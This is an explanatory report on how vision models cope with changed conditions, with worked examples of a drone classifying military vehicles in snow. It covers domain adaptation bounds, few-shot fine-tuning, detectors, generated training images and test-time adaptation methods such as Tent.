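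They give a mathematical example in which the same data lead to different error rates under covariate shift and label shift. In a version with vehicles, a crude classifier marks every tall vehicle as military. In the source environment, half the vehicles are military, and 90% of military vehicles and 30% of civilian ones are tall, so the classifier is wrong 20% of the time. At the new front, video shows that only 36% of vehicles are tall, which fits two explanations. One is label shift, where military vehicles now make up only 10% of traffic, but each kind looks the same as before. The error then rises to 28%. The other is covariate shift, where tall vehicles have become rarer, but a tall vehicle is still military 75% of the time and a low one is still civilian 87.5% of the time. The error then falls to 17%.

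Estimates can still be useful when the assumption behind them is roughly right. Garg and colleagues propose a simple method called Average Thresholded Confidence. If a model is wrong on 5% of held-back source images, developers find the confidence score below which 5% of those images fall. If 20% of target images fall below the same score, the estimated target error is 20%. Across a range of image and text datasets, this method predicted accuracy two to four times as precisely as earlier methods. However, it depends on confidence falling when accuracy falls, so it would probably have missed the failure of the US Air Force's missile classifier, whose confidence scores stayed high as its accuracy fell sharply.

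Another approach trains a second model to agree with the first on source images and to disagree with it as much as possible on target images. If the two models still disagree little on target images, the first model's target error should be limited. *ODD* (2025) refines this idea, but its bound still contains the shared error, which is zero only if one labelling rule fits both environments. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that research on estimating performance has mostly relied on strong assumptions about where the change comes from.

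Guarantees for each separate class face the same difficulty. A cautious developer might want the software to list possible labels for each vehicle, with the right label on the list 95% of the time for every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves that unlabelled target data cannot secure this if both the images and the labelling rule may change. To meet that target in every situation consistent with the data, the lists must include labels that are wrong in the actual situation.

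### Making two environments look alike

Developers can't measure the shared error, but they can try to lower the ceiling by reducing the distance. To do this, they train a network to convert images into internal features that look the same for both environments. One common method, domain-adversarial training, adds a second network that predicts from the features which environment an image came from, and trains the first network to produce features that make the second one fail.

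Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues showed in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) that alignment can raise the shared error. In their example, source points lie between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 have the label 1. Target points lie between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 have the label 1. All other points have the label 0. The rule "1 if the point is between −0.5 and 1.5" is right everywhere. Moving the source points up by one and the target points down by one makes both sets cover the range from 0 to 1, so the distance between them is zero. But the source points with label 1 are now in the upper half, and the target points with label 1 are in the lower half. Every model is therefore wrong about each position in exactly one environment, so its two error rates add up to 1. Alignment has removed the distance but raised the shared error from 0 to 1.

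Alignment also causes trouble when the mix of classes changes. Suppose half the vehicles are military in the source environment and one in twenty at the new front. If the features have the same distribution in both places, the model must mark the same share of vehicles as military in both. Whatever that share is, the two error rates must add up to at least 45 percentage points, the difference between 50% and 5%. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower limit that also covers imperfect alignment:

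$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

The Jensen–Shannon distance $d_{JS}$ measures how much two distributions differ, on a scale from 0 to 1. $Y_S$ and $Y_T$ are the labels in the two environments, and $Z_S$ and $Z_T$ are the features. The limit applies when the labels differ between the environments at least as much as the features do. In the vehicle example, the limit is only about 0.10, so it is far from the strictest possible, as the team acknowledges.

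The team also ran domain-adversarial training on three collections of digit images, with some digits more common in one collection than in another. In all four pairings they plotted, accuracy on the target collection rose to a peak in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. The researchers could see the peak because they had target labels. A developer without them would see only the rising source accuracy and wouldn't know when to stop training.

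*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) traces a related failure to lost information. A network that discards whatever distinguishes two environments may also discard details it needs for the task, and the resulting error cannot be detected without labels. For example, snow camouflage distinguishes winter pictures from summer ones, but it may also be a good sign that a vehicle is military.

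### What target labels are worth

If a force can label some images at the new front, the question becomes how much they add to the large set it already has. Hanneke and Kpotufe answer this in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (2020) with a number $\rho$, the transfer exponent. It is the smallest number for which every available model satisfies the following inequality, with some constant $C$:

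$$C \cdot \mathcal{E}_S(h) \;\ge\; \mathcal{E}_T(h)^{\rho}$$

The excess error $\mathcal{E}$ is how much worse a model is than the best available one. If $C = 1$ and a model has an excess error of 1% on farmland, its excess error in snow is at most 1% when $\rho$ is 1, 10% when $\rho$ is 2, and about 32% when $\rho$ is 4.

When source and target labels are equally noisy, an exponent of $\rho$ means that $n$ source images are worth about $n^{1/\rho}$ target images, ignoring constants. Ten thousand farmland images are worth 10,000 snow images if $\rho$ is 1, 100 if it is 2, and only 10 if it is 4. In the last case, the drone operators' 20 labelled snow images contain more useful information than all 10,000 farmland images.

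Hanneke and Kpotufe also prove that no method can do better than this by more than roughly a constant factor. A developer could get close to the best possible result by using only the more informative of the two datasets, but nobody knows $\rho$ in advance. One of their procedures therefore trains a model on each dataset and keeps the source model unless it does worse on the target data than the target model by more than chance would explain. This protects against misleading source data even if no model is good in both environments. With 20 images, though, chance can explain large differences, so the check would catch only serious failures.

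Transfer can also be easier in one direction than in the other, which an ordinary, symmetric measure of distance cannot capture. This happens because environments differ in how many borderline cases they contain. A model trained on many half-hidden vehicles has learned where the boundary between the classes lies, so it should cope well where most vehicles are in plain view, while transfer in the opposite direction is harder. In some cases $\rho$ is below 1, and a model learns more from source images full of borderline cases than from images of the target. This suggests that an army preparing for an unknown front should look for difficult images rather than simply collect more.

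With enough target labels, adding source data does more harm than good. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues calculated the best mixture of source and target data for settings close to their review experiment. Above about 3,130 target labels, their error bound was lowest when training ignored the source data, however many source examples were available. This is because data from a different environment introduce a bias that more of the same data cannot remove. The same reasoning applies to drones, though the exact figure comes from a loose bound and won't carry over to them.

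### When earlier learning does harm

Negative transfer is the target error after transfer minus the target error of a model trained on target data alone. If a fine-tuned farmland detector is wrong on 35% of snow images and a detector trained only on snow is wrong on 30%, the negative transfer is 5 percentage points. *Bayesian Meta-Learning with Expert Feedback for Task-Shift Adaptation through Causal Embeddings* (2026) takes this definition from work by Wang and colleagues in 2019.

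In *Towards Understanding Feature Learning in Parameter Transfer* (2025), Yuan, Meng and colleagues analysed how negative transfer can arise in a small image network. Each input contains a patch of useful signal and a patch of noise, and only part of the signal is shared between the old and new tasks. The new network copies some of the old network's parameters and starts the rest at random. When the shared signal is strong, copying helps, and it helps more if the old network was trained on many clean examples. When the shared signal is very weak, copying can be worse than starting afresh, even if the old network was well trained, because training made the copied parameters large and they amplify noise instead of signal in the new task. High accuracy on farmland therefore doesn't rule out negative transfer in snow.

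*Sharing Corrections across Tasks* (2026) reports a large effect of this kind in robotics. Researchers started with a pretrained robot policy, a model that turns observations into movements, and trained an add-on to correct its actions in two tasks. Success in those tasks rose from 18% to 87%, but in 18 other tasks it fell from 23% to about 5%, a loss that a team testing only the two training tasks would have missed. The add-on rescued about 4% of all attempts at those 18 tasks and caused about 22% to fail that would have succeeded. With a second version, which added a correction to each action, success fell by only 3.5 points. Training on 16 and then 112 tasks instead of two reduced the damage for every version. These results compare the add-on with the uncorrected policy, not with a robot trained from scratch, but someone deciding whether to install an update needs the first comparison.

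### How far the worst case applies

The impossibility theorems treat every labelling that fits the data as possible, including many that nobody would take seriously. A developer who knows something about vehicles can rule most of them out, such as those in which a tank becomes a tractor when it snows.

The ceiling of Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues can also be too high when transfer is easy. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which source points are spread evenly from 0 to 2, target points from 0 to 1, and the correct cut-off is 0.5. A model with a cut-off of 0.6 is wrong about 5% of source points and 10% of target points. No model's target error is more than twice its source error, so more source data can bring both errors down to zero. But the usual measures of distance stay at 0.25, because they also include bad models that training would never select. A developer who relied on them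 would wrongly conclude that the error could not fall below 25%.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which unlabelled examples from the new environment provably reduce the number of labelled examples needed from the original one. Even in these settings, the total data required grows without limit as the range of possible inputs grows.

These replies are more convincing when the change comes from weather than when it comes from an enemy. Weather doesn't change to exploit a model's errors, but an army that knows the model classifies covered trucks as transport has a reason to put launchers under the covers. The army's options are limited, since a tank still needs tracks and a gun, but within those limits it will look for the cases that the model gets wrong.

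Theory from 2025 and 2026 has narrowed the gap in a few places. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) removes the source error from the ceiling by changing the goal of training. Training looks for a model that stays close to every good candidate, rather than only minimising errors on source data. On target images, the model should disagree with each candidate no more often than that candidate errs on source data, apart from a small margin. If some candidate is good in both environments, the model must then be close to it in the target. In the earlier example, the ceiling would fall from 0.39 to about 0.34, provided the distance stayed the same. The shared error remains, and Stavropoulos confirms that it is unavoidable in the worst case.

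In other research, on testable learning with distribution shift, an algorithm compares labelled source data with unlabelled target data, then either produces a model with a certificate of near-optimal error or rejects the new environment. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this to some neural networks without any assumption about the target data. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) compares this approach with a finer-grained one that abstains on individual inputs. The finer-grained approach would probably suit a drone better, since its operators can check a few doubtful vehicles themselves but can't choose a different battlefield.

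Such a certificate still guarantees only low error relative to the shared error, and the algorithm has to accept whenever source and target images have the same distribution. If launchers replace the cargo under the same covers, the images don't change, so the algorithm accepts even though the correct labels have changed. Computing time is another obstacle. Even for classifiers that draw a single straight boundary, halving the permitted error roughly quadruples the exponent in the running time of the known general method.

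The small-sample guarantee in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?* (2026) also weakens as the distance between the source and target environments grows.

The most encouraging result for a force with 20 images comes from Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*. They consider a pretrained model with an adapter, a small trainable part inserted between its layers. In most earlier analyses, better pretraining removed one source of error but didn't change how quickly the remaining error fell with each new target label. Fukuchi and colleagues prove that it can also make the remaining error fall faster, if larger pretrained models need simpler adapters to reach the right answers. Their experiments with image networks, and with language models equipped to process images, fit this pattern. If snow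 shifts a vehicle's features in a regular way, a simple adapter could correct for it with few examples. Developers need at least some labels from the front to find out whether it does, because that depends on the correct answers for snow images.

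## How much can be learned from a handful of labelled examples?

In theory, 20 labelled images from a new front can be more useful than thousands from the old one. In practice, they mostly help a pretrained network choose among its existing features, the visual patterns it learned to respond to in pretraining. When the task is to recognise vehicles in snow, for example, a few images can help a lot if pretraining covered something similar, but even 50 of each class may achieve little if it didn't.

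Researchers call the number of labelled examples per class the number of "shots". A five-shot task with five classes uses 25 examples, slightly more than the drone's operators have.

### Four ways to use the snow images

Most few-shot methods treat the network as two parts. The larger part, the feature extractor, turns a picture of a vehicle into a list of, say, 512 numbers. One number might rise when the picture contains tracks and another when it contains large side windows, though many have no obvious meaning. For each class, the final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get a score.

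The simplest method keeps the feature extractor unchanged and trains a new final layer. With three classes (tank, truck and car) and 512 features, this layer has 3 × 512 = 1,536 weights, few enough for 20 images to be of some use. If the pictures labelled "tank" contain tracks, training increases the weight connecting the track feature to the "tank" class.

Comparing class averages needs no further training at all. Developers run the labelled images through the extractor and average the features for each class:

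$$c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f(x_j)$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the list of features for image $x_j$, and $N$ is the number of labelled images of class $k$. The software gives a new vehicle the label of the class with the nearest average. Suppose there are only two features, tracks and side windows. Tanks average (0.8, 0.1) and trucks average (0.2, 0.7). A half-hidden vehicle at (0.6, 0.3) is 0.28 from the tank average and 0.57 from the truck average, so the software labels it a tank.

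Both methods depend on the extractor's features. If none of them responds to a red cross, ambulances and white vans will have nearly the same average features, and more pictures of ambulances won't separate them.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, does change the features, but only within limits. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 1,000 others has a million weights, written as a matrix $W$. LoRA keeps these fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

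$$W' = W + BA$$

If $B$ is 1,000 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 1,000, training has to set 16,000 numbers instead of a million. This makes the network less able to memorise the 20 images. The additions also fit in a small file, which is easier to send over a weak radio link, and removing them restores the original model.

Meta-learning moves most of the work to before deployment. Developers split a large labelled dataset into thousands of small practice tasks. In each task, the model receives a few images of each of, say, five classes, adapts to them, and then classifies other images of the same classes. A well-known method called MAML looks for starting parameters $\theta$ from which this adaptation works well. It first takes a training step on the few labelled images:

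$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_{\text{few}}(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L_{\text{few}}$ points in the direction in which the loss on those images rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. MAML then adjusts the starting point $\theta$ to reduce the loss that the adapted parameters $\theta'$ produce on the other images. After enough practice tasks, the model should learn to recognise a new vehicle from a few images, provided those tasks resemble the real one.

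### Fine-tuning against meta-learning

*A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested how well few-shot methods work when the new task differs from the training tasks. The researchers first trained small networks on some bird species and tested them on others, with five labelled photos of each new species to learn from. MAML, which trains a network to adapt in a few small steps, was right 76% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary network with a new final layer. When they trained larger networks on photos of everyday objects and gave them the same kind of bird task, the ordinary network with a new final layer reached 66% and MAML only 51%. Part of this change came from the larger network, which narrowed the gaps between methods even when training and testing both used birds. MAML's accuracy also rose considerably once the researchers let it take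 as many steps as the simpler method.

In *A Broader Study of Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning*, Guo, Codella and colleagues (2019) tested networks on images further removed from everyday photos. They pretrained small networks on everyday photos, then tested them on five-class tasks with diseased crops, satellite images, skin lesions and chest X-rays. Each figure below is an average over 600 random tasks in which guessing would be right 20% of the time. All columns except the last use five labelled images per class.

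| Images | Untrained network, new final layer | Pretrained network, new final layer | Whole network fine-tuned | Meta-learning with class averages | Whole network fine-tuned, 50 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crop diseases | 70% | 87% | 89% | 80% | 98% |
| Satellite images | 58% | 76% | 79% | 73% | 91% |
| Skin lesions | 38% | 44% | 48% | 40% | 66% |
| Chest X-rays | 22% | 25% | 26% | 24% | 35% |

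Averaged across all the tests, the meta-learning methods trailed simple fine-tuning by 12.8%, and one of them did worse than an untrained network. Replacing random features with pretrained ones raised average accuracy from 54% to 64%, while letting the examples alter those features added only 3 points more. Pretraining helped so little with X-rays, which look very different from everyday photos, that the network was still wrong about two times in three even with ten times as many examples.

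Beyond selection, labelled examples can change the network itself. In *Revisiting Fine-tuning for Few-shot Learning* (2019), a change of image type lowered a network's accuracy by 15.9 points when its features stayed fixed, but by only 6.9 points when the whole network was fine-tuned on five images per class. Guo and colleagues also found that the first layer, which detects simple patterns such as edges, changed most during fine-tuning.

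Classifying satellite images by comparing them with class averages worked slightly better than training a final layer with five examples per class (82% against 79%), but worse with 50 (88% against 91%). This is probably because a single average describes a class poorly when its images look different, such as a tank seen from the front and from the side.

Later work has partly restored the case for meta-learning. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning with Meta Fine-Tuning* (2020) combines it with fine-tuning, using the practice tasks to find parameters that are easy to fine-tune. *Adversarial Feature Augmentation for Cross-domain Few-shot Classification* (2022) varies the features during practice to imitate a change of environment, and consistently beat fine-tuning both with one image per class and with five. An army would still have to choose its practice tasks before knowing where it will fight.

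### Detectors that start from words

The networks in those older tests were trained on a narrow range of photos. Many current detectors are trained on huge collections of images paired with text, so a user can type "ambulance" and the detector will search for one without any labelled examples. Researchers call this zero-shot detection.

Open-vocabulary detectors, which search for objects by typed name, work poorly on aerial images on their own. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five of them on 3,592 aerial images with 80 categories. The best had an F1 score of 27.6%, where 100% would mean finding every object with no false alarms. Performance varied from 53% on one collection of images to 12% on another. Rewording the typed names hardly helped, but cutting the list from 80 names to about three per image improved results 15-fold. The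 detectors' main problem was therefore confusing categories, which operators could reduce simply by limiting the search to vehicles that might plausibly be there.

A few labelled examples help much more. In *Roboflow100-VL*, Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 image collections with 564 classes that are rare on the internet. They scored detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more objects, draws more accurate boxes and raises fewer false alarms. Yu, Sha and colleagues (2026) later improved on these results in *A Closer Look at Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection*. The table gives the scores for aerial images.

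| Detector | Labelled examples | Aerial score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, trained on images and text | None | 21.8 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
| YOLOv8 (medium), trained without text | 10 per class | 16.3 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
| GroundingDINO | 10 per class | 31.8 | Robicheaux and colleagues |
| SAM3, a newer model trained on far more data | 10 per class | 33.9 | Yu and colleagues |
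| A version of GroundingDINO with improved fine-tuning | 10 per class | 41.5 | Yu and colleagues |
| LW-DETR (medium) | Full training sets | 55.2 | Robicheaux and colleagues |

With ten examples per class, the best method closed roughly 60% of the gap between using class names alone and training on the full datasets. Ordinary fine-tuning of the same model scored 32.4, so about 9 points came from better use of the same examples. Yu and colleagues first train only the later layers, keeping the image-processing layers fixed, and train the whole network only when progress stalls. They also run several of the later layers in parallel and average their predictions. The comparison with SAM3 is less exact than the others because its developers chose their final version differently.

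The first examples improve performance the most. On DIOR, another collection of aerial images, Yu and colleagues' base model scored 5.3 with no examples. Their method raised this to 24.6 with one example per class, 35.3 with five and 41.5 with ten.

General-purpose models that can read images did badly at this kind of task in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.4 on the aerial images when given class names and 6.0 when shown example images. Robicheaux and colleagues found that newer Gemini models did better than older ones, but showing a model examples generally helped less than training it on them.

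These results come from conditions a little easier than those at the front. The Roboflow100-VL detectors had a second small set of labelled images for deciding when to stop training, which the drone's operators don't have. When Robicheaux and colleagues trained a small detector ten times on the same examples, its score on a single collection typically varied by about 2 points, so a gain of that size after one update could be due to chance.

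Few-shot detectors can also be overconfident. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on one type of image, such as aerial scenes, then added images of insects, clip art, industrial defects and underwater life to the test set. All the methods lost accuracy because they reported targets in the unrelated images, and the loss was greater with fewer training examples. A drone's detector tuned on 20 snow images could make the same kind of mistake over a town. It may also get worse at detecting targets in summer scenes, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

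Many drones carry thermal cameras for night flights. *ThermEval* (2026) used thermal images to test models that combine images and language, and found that the models relied too much on what the words suggested and too little on the heat signal. Fine-tuning helped, but not enough for safety-critical use. Radar images differ even more from everyday photos, because they record reflected radio waves instead of light and colour. If the pattern in Guo and colleagues' results holds for radar, a few radar examples will do little to improve a model pretrained on photos.

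### Examples from soldiers' ordinary work

Soldiers in contact with an enemy can't stop to label examples by drawing boxes around objects in images. *Minimizing data requirements for soldier-interactive AI/ML applications through opportunistic sensing*, by Lance, Larkin and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory (2020), proposed collecting examples from tasks that soldiers already perform. Firing a weapon or placing a marker on a map suggests that the camera was pointing at something important. DSIAC, a Pentagon information centre, describes the aim as gathering this data as unobtrusively as possible from sensors already in place for other reasons.

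One experiment tried this in a simulated mission with ten participants. They marked the video frames in which targets of three classes first appeared, then marked the targets' positions in those frames during a short review afterwards. The researchers took a detector trained on one class and retrained it on these images of a new one. With as few as eight images, it scored 85.6 out of 100 on unseen pictures of the new class, using a measure that accepts loosely drawn boxes. Ten minutes of retraining was enough for a score of 58.3. The researchers also covered random parts of the images to make 192 times as many training pictures, which improved the ratio of correct detections to false alarms and helped with small or partly hidden targets.

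This is the closest published match to the drone's 20 images, and it is encouraging. But simulated scenes vary less than a real front, and the participants had time to review their marks. Operators also can't mark a well-camouflaged tank they overlook, so the detector gets no example of the vehicles it most needs to learn. If a soldier fires at the wrong thing, that supplies a wrong label unless someone catches the mistake in the review.

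Ganger, Bloch and Haggerty (2024), in *Transfer learning for adaptable autonomy*, studied a different task, predicting how a target will move so that an autonomous vehicle can track it. They separately tested changes to the target's behaviour, the mission, the adversary and the environment. Earlier training helped in all four tests, even when the network's inputs or outputs changed. They report in the abstract that smaller training sets were enough, but not how much smaller, so the result supports reusing a tracking model but doesn't show how many examples an army would need.

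Soldiers can also teach a machine by demonstrating a task and correcting its mistakes. *Cycle-of-Learning for Autonomous Systems from Human Interaction* (2018) describes a sequence in which a person first demonstrates a task, then takes over when the machine goes wrong, and later only criticises its performance. In *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*, Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) tested the first two stages on a simulated drone landing on a ground vehicle. A person flew several landings with a joystick, and a small network learned to imitate the commands. The network then flew the drone while the person watched. Whenever the drone strayed, the person held down a trigger to take control. The software added these corrections to the training data and updated the network immediately.

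Combining demonstrations with corrections worked better than demonstrations alone with the same amount of human input, and it needed 32% less data on average to reach that performance. A good pilot rarely drifts far off course, so demonstrations contain few examples of how to recover. Corrections provide those examples in situations where the network has failed.

The network only had to learn how to fly, because a separate hand-written program found the landing pad in the camera image and passed its position to the network. The result is therefore not evidence about recognising targets. Nicholas Waytowich, one of the researchers, told Osborn of the defence site Warrior Maven several years ago that he wanted soldiers to be able to adapt AI in the field, but that "AI isn't quite there yet" and usually needed a team of engineers behind it.

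### The ambulance problem

Even a method that learns well from a few examples needs the right ones. Suppose ambulances appear in 1 of every 500 frames of the drone's video. The chance that 20 frames picked at random include at least one is:

$$1 - \left(\frac{499}{500}\right)^{20} \approx 0.04$$

If ambulances appear in 0.2% of frames and operators label 20 frames at random, there is a 96% chance that none of the 20 shows an ambulance. The operators would need about 1,500 random frames to be 95% sure of at least one that does, and about 4,600 to be equally sure of five. Labelling 20 consecutive frames is worse, because if each ambulance stays in view for ten frames, the chance of including one falls from about 4% to about 0.6%. Overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, because a detector that missed every ambulance could still be right on 99.8% of frames.

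Photographs of enemy vehicles can be rare in the same way. Luotsinen, Kamrani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep learning with limited data*, a report for the Swedish Armed Forces, that an army can photograph its own vehicles from any angle and in any weather, but usually can't do this with a capable opponent's.

Operators can solve the simplest part of the problem by choosing examples deliberately, such as by searching old footage for ambulances or filming one of their own in the snow. Good choices also make each example more useful. When Robicheaux and colleagues compared ways of picking examples from a collection of street scenes, five well-chosen examples per class gave a score of 18.3, while ten random ones gave 17.2. For the rarest classes, choosing well raised the five-example score from 4.1 to 5.6, which is still very low. Finding good examples also required trying many sets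 on a separate labelled collection, which a unit at the front wouldn't have. A simpler rule that picked the largest objects did slightly better than random selection overall but worse on the rarest classes with five examples, scoring 3.5.

Software can help find examples to label. The method in *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025) starts with a typed description and chooses borderline candidates for a person to label. It reached a score of 54 on a large collection of aerial images. For some classes, however, the first search found no candidates to label. The same could happen with an ambulance that the detector classifies as a van. Kitware, an American software company, warned in a 2024 presentation that most methods misclassify new objects as known ones, which makes confidence scores an unreliable way to find them.

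Deliberate selection also creates a label shift. If ambulances appear in 5 of the 20 training images but only 1 in 500 frames in use, the model may report far too many. Even if it found 90% of them and gave a false report in 1% of the other frames, only about 15% of its ambulance reports would be right. Some excess may be acceptable, because a false report might lead an army to spare a legitimate target, whereas a missed ambulance could get patients and medics killed. To measure the excess, the operators need a separate, random sample of frames, because the chosen examples, though good for training, give a misleading picture of how the detector will perform in use.

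Choosing the labelled examples more carefully can't add information that the camera didn't record. If snow covers the red cross on an ambulance's roof, a picture taken from directly above may contain nothing that distinguishes the ambulance from a van.

### What generated images can add

When real pictures are scarce, developers can make more. The simplest way is to rotate, blur or recolour the ones they have. They can also use an image generator trained on millions of photos, or render a 3D model of a vehicle in different scenes, which produces perfect labels automatically.

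In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (2026), Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues tested image generation at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They had 8 or 24 real photos of each of 15 military vehicles, including tanks, howitzers and trucks. A general image generator can draw a plausible armoured vehicle but doesn't reproduce the details of each type accurately, so the team used LoRA to train a separate addition for each vehicle on those photos. Each version produced 150 new images in varied settings. Another program drew boxes around the vehicles, and each image was labelled with the vehicle its generator had been trained to draw.

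The team trained a detector on the real and generated images and tested it on 449 real photos. With eight real photos per vehicle, the generated images raised its score by up to 8 points. Guiding the generator with outlines from 3D models, which fixed the vehicle's pose and the viewpoint, raised it a further 4.1 points with eight photos but did not help with 24.

Eight photos produced these gains without any new real pictures because the generator had already learned a great deal about light, weather and landscapes. It can put a familiar vehicle in a snowstorm, but if all eight photos show the vehicle's front, it has no information about the back and may produce a plausible but wrong version. The test photos also came from the same web collection as the training photos, so the experiment measured learning from few examples, not adaptation to new battlefield conditions.

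Other studies found less benefit from generated images. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes a study in which classifiers trained on generated images consistently did worse than those trained on suitable real photos from the generator's own training data. A force that needs pictures of ambulances in snow should therefore search existing archives before it generates any. Yu and colleagues found that generated images helped with common objects in cartoon style but added little in specialised fields such as industrial defects. Luotsinen and colleagues similarly found that the gap in realism often limited performance when simulators and generators were put to military use.

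Once the operators have a few good photos of the ambulance, they could use generated images to add variety. They would need to check the markings in these images, because a detector trained on hundreds of ambulances with the wrong symbol will learn that symbol. They should also test the detector on real photos, since test images from the same generator would repeat the generator's mistakes.

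## Can a system adjust itself without labels while it operates?

Learning from a few examples still requires someone to label them. Over the snowy front, the reconnaissance drone records thousands of images that nobody has labelled. Test-time adaptation uses these images alone to adjust the model during the flight. On standard tests, it recovers a good part of the accuracy lost to fog, blur or snow. But some of the methods that help most at first can ruin the model if they run for too long or learn from images that are too alike.

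### Recomputing the averages

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep internal signals within a standard range. For each feature $x$, such a layer subtracts an average $\mu$, divides by the typical spread $\sigma$, and then applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Developers normally fix $\mu$ and $\sigma$ using the training images. Suppose one feature responds to brightness and averages 40 on farmland, with a spread of 10. A value of 50 then becomes +1 before scaling. In snow the same feature averages 90, so a patch slightly brighter than average, at 100, becomes +6, a value that later layers rarely received in training. If the software recomputes the average from the snow images, the patch's value becomes +1.

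This recomputation is the simplest form of test-time adaptation. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) and Schneider, Rusak and colleagues' *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) proposed it at about the same time. Schneider's team tested it on ImageNet-C, a set of 50,000 everyday photos in 1,000 classes, with artificial noise, blur, snow, fog and other damage at five levels of severity. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a common network, rose from 39.2% to 50.7% without labels or further training.

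Averages from very few images are unreliable. The network needed about eight images before the new averages worked better than the old ones. Blending the two helps:

$$\bar{\mu} = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average from training, $\mu_t$ is the average over $n$ new images, and $N$ is a number developers choose to control how much weight the training average gets. With $N = 16$, a single new image gets 6% of the weight, which was still enough to improve accuracy.

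The benefit of recomputing the averages depends on the model. When Schneider and colleagues tried this on networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures, the gain disappeared, and the largest network got slightly worse. The benefit also depends on what the camera sees. If the drone films only a column of tanks for a minute, a feature that responds to tracks has a high value in every image. The recomputed average is then high too, and subtracting it removes the signal that identifies a tank.

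### Making the model more confident

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and trained the model during use. Without labels they could not compute an ordinary loss, so they used the entropy of the model's own predictions:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c$. Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one class, and high when it spreads it over many. For each batch of images, the method, also known as Tent, recomputes the averages, produces its answers, and then lowers the entropy by adjusting the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. The team had observed that confident predictions are more often right, and hoped that raising confidence would also raise accuracy.

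The case of two classes shows what this training does. Let $z$ be the model's score for "military" minus its score for "civilian", so that the probability of "military" is:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The entropy is $H = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which equals $-z$, and the slope of $p$ with respect to $z$ is $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives:

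$$\frac{dH}{dz} = -z\,p(1-p)$$

Training moves $z$ against this slope, so a positive $z$ rises and a negative $z$ falls. Each step strengthens the answer the model already rates as more likely, even if it is wrong, because the formula does not include the correct label. The size of the slope is zero when the model rates both answers as equally likely, peaks at about 0.22 when it gives one answer a probability of 82%, and approaches zero again as that probability nears 100%.

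All images pass through the same parameters, so a change made for one affects the others. Suppose training can adjust only one shared number, which is added to every $z$. The batch contains three military vehicles with $z = 1$ and a civilian van with $z = -0.5$, so all four answers are right. At first, each military vehicle pushes the shared number up by 0.20, and the van pushes it down by 0.12. If each step moves the number by the average of the four pushes, the van's score turns positive after the fourth step. The model then marks all four vehicles as military and is more confident about the three military ones than before. If the batch had held two vehicles at $z = 1$ and two at $z = -1$, the pushes would have cancelled out.

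A real network has thousands of scales and shifts, so training can also separate different kinds of image, and this produces the gains. On ImageNet-C, Tent cut the error to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputing the averages alone. It also cut the error from 18.2% to 10.0% when a model trained on photographed house numbers had to read handwritten digits. When a model trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers, which is much harder, Tent raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

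Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) found in *The Entropy Enigma* that the method's success depends only partly on whether most answers start out right. They applied Tent to noisy photos after removing every one that the model had initially classified correctly. Accuracy on separate photos still rose by 10.5 points, nearly as much as the 12.4 points with all the photos included.

Their explanation is that lowering entropy pulls the features of similar images together into clusters. Accuracy rises at first, while these clusters stay close to the class averages from the original training, then falls after many more steps as the clusters drift away from those averages. The clusters became tighter in more than 98% of cases in both phases, so a developer can't predict the fall from tightness. Distance from the original averages is a better warning sign, but calculating those averages requires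 the training data, and most test-time methods are designed for systems that don't have it on board. A developer could probably solve this by storing the class averages before deployment, since they take up very little memory.

Press and colleagues also found a way to estimate accuracy during adaptation. They counted how many of the model's answers changed, giving more weight to those it had been confident about. Their estimates were off by an average of 5.75 percentage points across 23 datasets. This method could be used to detect a drop in accuracy, but not one caused by concept shift, such as when a familiar cargo truck now hides a rocket launcher.

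### Training on the model's own answers

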